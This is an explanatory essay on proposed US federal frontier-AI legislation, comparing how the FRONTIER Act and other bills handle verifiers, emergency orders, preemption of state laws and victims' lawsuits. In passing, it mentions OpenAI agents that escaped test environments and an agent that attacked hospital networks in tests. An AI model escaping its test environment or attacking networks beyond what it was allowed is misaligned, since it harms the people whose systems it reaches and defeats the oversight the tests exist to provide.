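The biggest change is the addition of verifiers. As in Illinois, the annual auditor would check only whether a developer had followed its framework. For companies in the top tier, a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department would also have to judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate, so a framework as weak as Company B's could fail. Verifiers could see unredacted records and would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry.

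Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is lenient if it simply compares expected values. A model expected to produce $50 billion in benefits could pass with a 4 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, because the expected loss would be only $40 billion. The bill also doesn't specify how to weigh deaths against profits.

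A verifier's advice isn't binding either. The developer has 14 days to describe in writing what it will do, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The developer sends the results to the under secretary and publishes a summary of the verifier's report with a redacted copy. The July text sets no fine for rejecting the advice. Unless the danger is imminent, the main consequence for the developer is having to post a critical report on its own website, and that report would be very useful to anyone who later sued.

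#### Emergency orders

If the danger is imminent, the secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, a power that none of the three states has given its officials. Suppose a verifier finds on March 1 that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen and that its filters don't work. The process could run as follows:

1. The verifier must refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours, by March 4.
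2. The secretary serves a provisional order on March 5. Normally the developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip that step if there is no time.
3. The developer has until March 15 to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to decide after receiving the request.
4. The provisional order expires by April 19 unless the secretary has replaced it with a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal requires a fresh finding of imminent risk.

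A developer that defied an order could owe up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully defied one could go to prison for up to ten years. The developer couldn't challenge the provisional order in court until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds, so a company could lose up to 45 days of sales before a judge looked at the evidence. That is a serious loss if the secretary is wrong or is punishing a company for political reasons, but a court case might take too long if the model really could help someone start an epidemic.

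An order could cover development as well as release, so the secretary could have stopped the tests from which OpenAI's agents escaped, but only if the secretary had known about the danger beforehand. SB 1047's release ban exempted evaluation.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from improvised bans, but it could leave the government without a backup if a court blocked the procedure.

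### Which state laws the July bill would displace

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause bars states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for incident reporting, outside auditing, and disclosure about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets.

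The bill doesn't name the state statutes. California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 aren't "new". Developers would answer that the bill's preemption clause covers laws a state tries to "enforce" as well as those it adopts. They would probably win, since otherwise the clause wouldn't cover the laws it mainly targets.

Some of SB 53 might survive. Its whistleblower protection doesn't govern developer disclosures, audits or incident reports, and the federal bill has no equivalent. SB 53 also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, while the federal bill penalizes false statements only in certain documents it requires, such as transparency reports, registration filings and responses to a verifier's assessment. If the federal bill displaced California's broader ban, OpenAI's public assurances about its test environments might fall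 outside both laws.

The clause might leave states free to impose heavier duties. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care and New York's original ban on deploying dangerous models don't fit neatly into any of the three areas. A state could therefore lose its power to demand a safety report but still be able to forbid a release, as long as it didn't require developers to get approval first. The sponsors almost certainly didn't intend this, and developers would argue that such a ban conflicted with the federal scheme.

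### Could victims still sue?

The FRONTIER Act does not mention tort or common law. Its closest provision lets states enforce "generally applicable laws" that don't target AI developers. Negligence law applies to everyone, and product liability law applies to manufacturers generally, so the provision should preserve most damages suits. It should also preserve California's claims against OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance.

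The bill's treatment of verifiers supports that reading. It makes them immune, under both federal and state law, from claims over catastrophes involving the models they assess. It gives developers no such immunity, though Congress evidently knew how to write such a provision.

The immunity is broad. A victim could sue a verifier only for death or serious physical injury, and only by proving willful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. A hospital that lost $10 million because a verifier had carelessly approved a model could recover nothing from the verifier.

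Claims against developers would still face two threats. One is that the preemption clause covers any "other requirement", which is close to the wording under which the patient lost in *Riegel*. If the hospital argues that the developer should have warned customers about an agent that attacked hospital networks in tests, the developer could call this a state requirement to disclose catastrophic risk. The hospital would reply that the duty to warn is old and applies to all manufacturers. The hospital has the better argument, but it might need an appeal to win.

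The other threat is an argument like the one in *Geier*. A developer could claim that because a licensed verifier had approved its safeguards, a jury shouldn't second-guess a system Congress had set up. The Supreme Court rejected a comparable argument in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) and let a patient sue over a drug label that federal regulators had approved. The FRONTIER Act's rules for frameworks are "minimum requirements", which also helps victims. Still, the drafters could remove most of the doubt by adding a sentence that preserves common-law claims.

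The AI LEAD Act would displace much less state law because it overrides only state laws that conflict with it. SB 53 would survive, since a developer can publish a safety framework in California and also pay damages under federal law. The Act would override a state law that let companies enforce the liability waivers the Act bans.

### The other federal proposals

An earlier federal bill than the FRONTIER Act also relied on something other than private suits. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to take part in the Department of Energy's testing program before deploying their systems. A year later, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, presumably this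 one.

By then Senate leaders were negotiating their own bill. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). The government could block an unsafe model, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as help with nuclear or biological weapons.

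This combination could hurt victims more than the FRONTIER Act would. If only the government could enforce the federal duty of care, and the ban on state laws covered common-law claims, the families of people killed by an engineered disease might be unable to sue anyone. The outcome would depend on the wording, and the negotiators had published no text by mid-September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

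The negotiators were Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with nuclear and biological weapons. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, still considered the talks the most likely route to a law that year, but they haven't produced one.

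Cantwell published a separate framework in October. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an assessment for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaced the state laws.

Anthropic was meanwhile circulating its own draft bill, which would preempt some state AI laws. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the leaked text. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

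In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today.

### The bills that keep stronger state laws

The House proposals of late 2026 dropped the attempt to override state laws. On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and give the government emergency power over dangerous models. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, wanted her state to be able to set further safeguards. The draft text was released on December 2, according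 to a notice from Targeted News Service.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Senator Adam Schiff's new MONITOR Act with the SAFE AI Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. None of the three would preempt stronger state laws, so Trahan's revision appears to drop the most disputed part of the July bill. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act goes furthest, because developers would need a license to release an advanced model.

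Most of these measures haven't got beyond a draft or a committee:

| Proposal | Effect on state frontier AI laws | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium (2025) | No enforcement for ten years | Removed by the Senate |
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Displaced only where they conflict | In committee |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | No limits on AI development for three years | Draft, followed by the FRONTIER Act |
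| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Displaced on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Referred to committee, since revised |
| Senate duty-of-care bill (September 2026) | Displaced for certain catastrophic risks | Not enacted |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Some displaced | Company proposal |
| SAFE AI Act (December 2026) | Stronger laws stay | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Stronger laws stay | Not enacted |
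| FRONTIER Act, revised text | Stronger laws stay | Not enacted |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the July bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on July 23. Supporters of these bills will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, where Democrats will still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

### One national standard or fifty?

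Supporters of preemption argue that companies can't sensibly follow a different AI law in every state. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors wanted uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Londono says experience with other digital technologies has shown that a patchwork is costly, confusing and self-defeating.

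State laws on frontier AI still differ little. California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions, and a developer can write one framework for all three. It can meet all their deadlines by reporting every critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are in immediate danger. New York's registration and Illinois's audit cost extra, but only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to pay for them. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws would be stronger if states began to require different technical tests, which could happen if California adopts the baseline standards Governor Newsom has proposed.

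A better argument for federal law is that states can't do some jobs well. A state attorney general can't easily test whether a model leaks nuclear weapons secrets, because the test requires classified knowledge. A ban in one state also does little about a pathogen designed in another. But Congress could give the Commerce Department the power to do these jobs without taking any power away from California.

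States have shown that they can pass AI laws while Congress argues. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* calls them laboratories of democracy and suggests that their modest laws, which mostly mirror what companies already do, could become the blueprint for a preemptive federal law. The July FRONTIER Act was very nearly such a law. If the moratorium had passed a year earlier, the Act's drafters would have had no working state laws to copy.

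Preemption would also leave safety rules to the federal government. If a future US attorney general chose not to pursue AI companies, state attorneys general could still sue under the FRONTIER Act, but states couldn't write stricter rules when a new danger appeared. The administration's views have changed quickly. Bullock describes officials who dismissed AI's national security risks for months, then changed course after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. By December, according to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Illinois had already put an audit requirement into law, and it would survive another change in the administration's views unless Congress preempted it.
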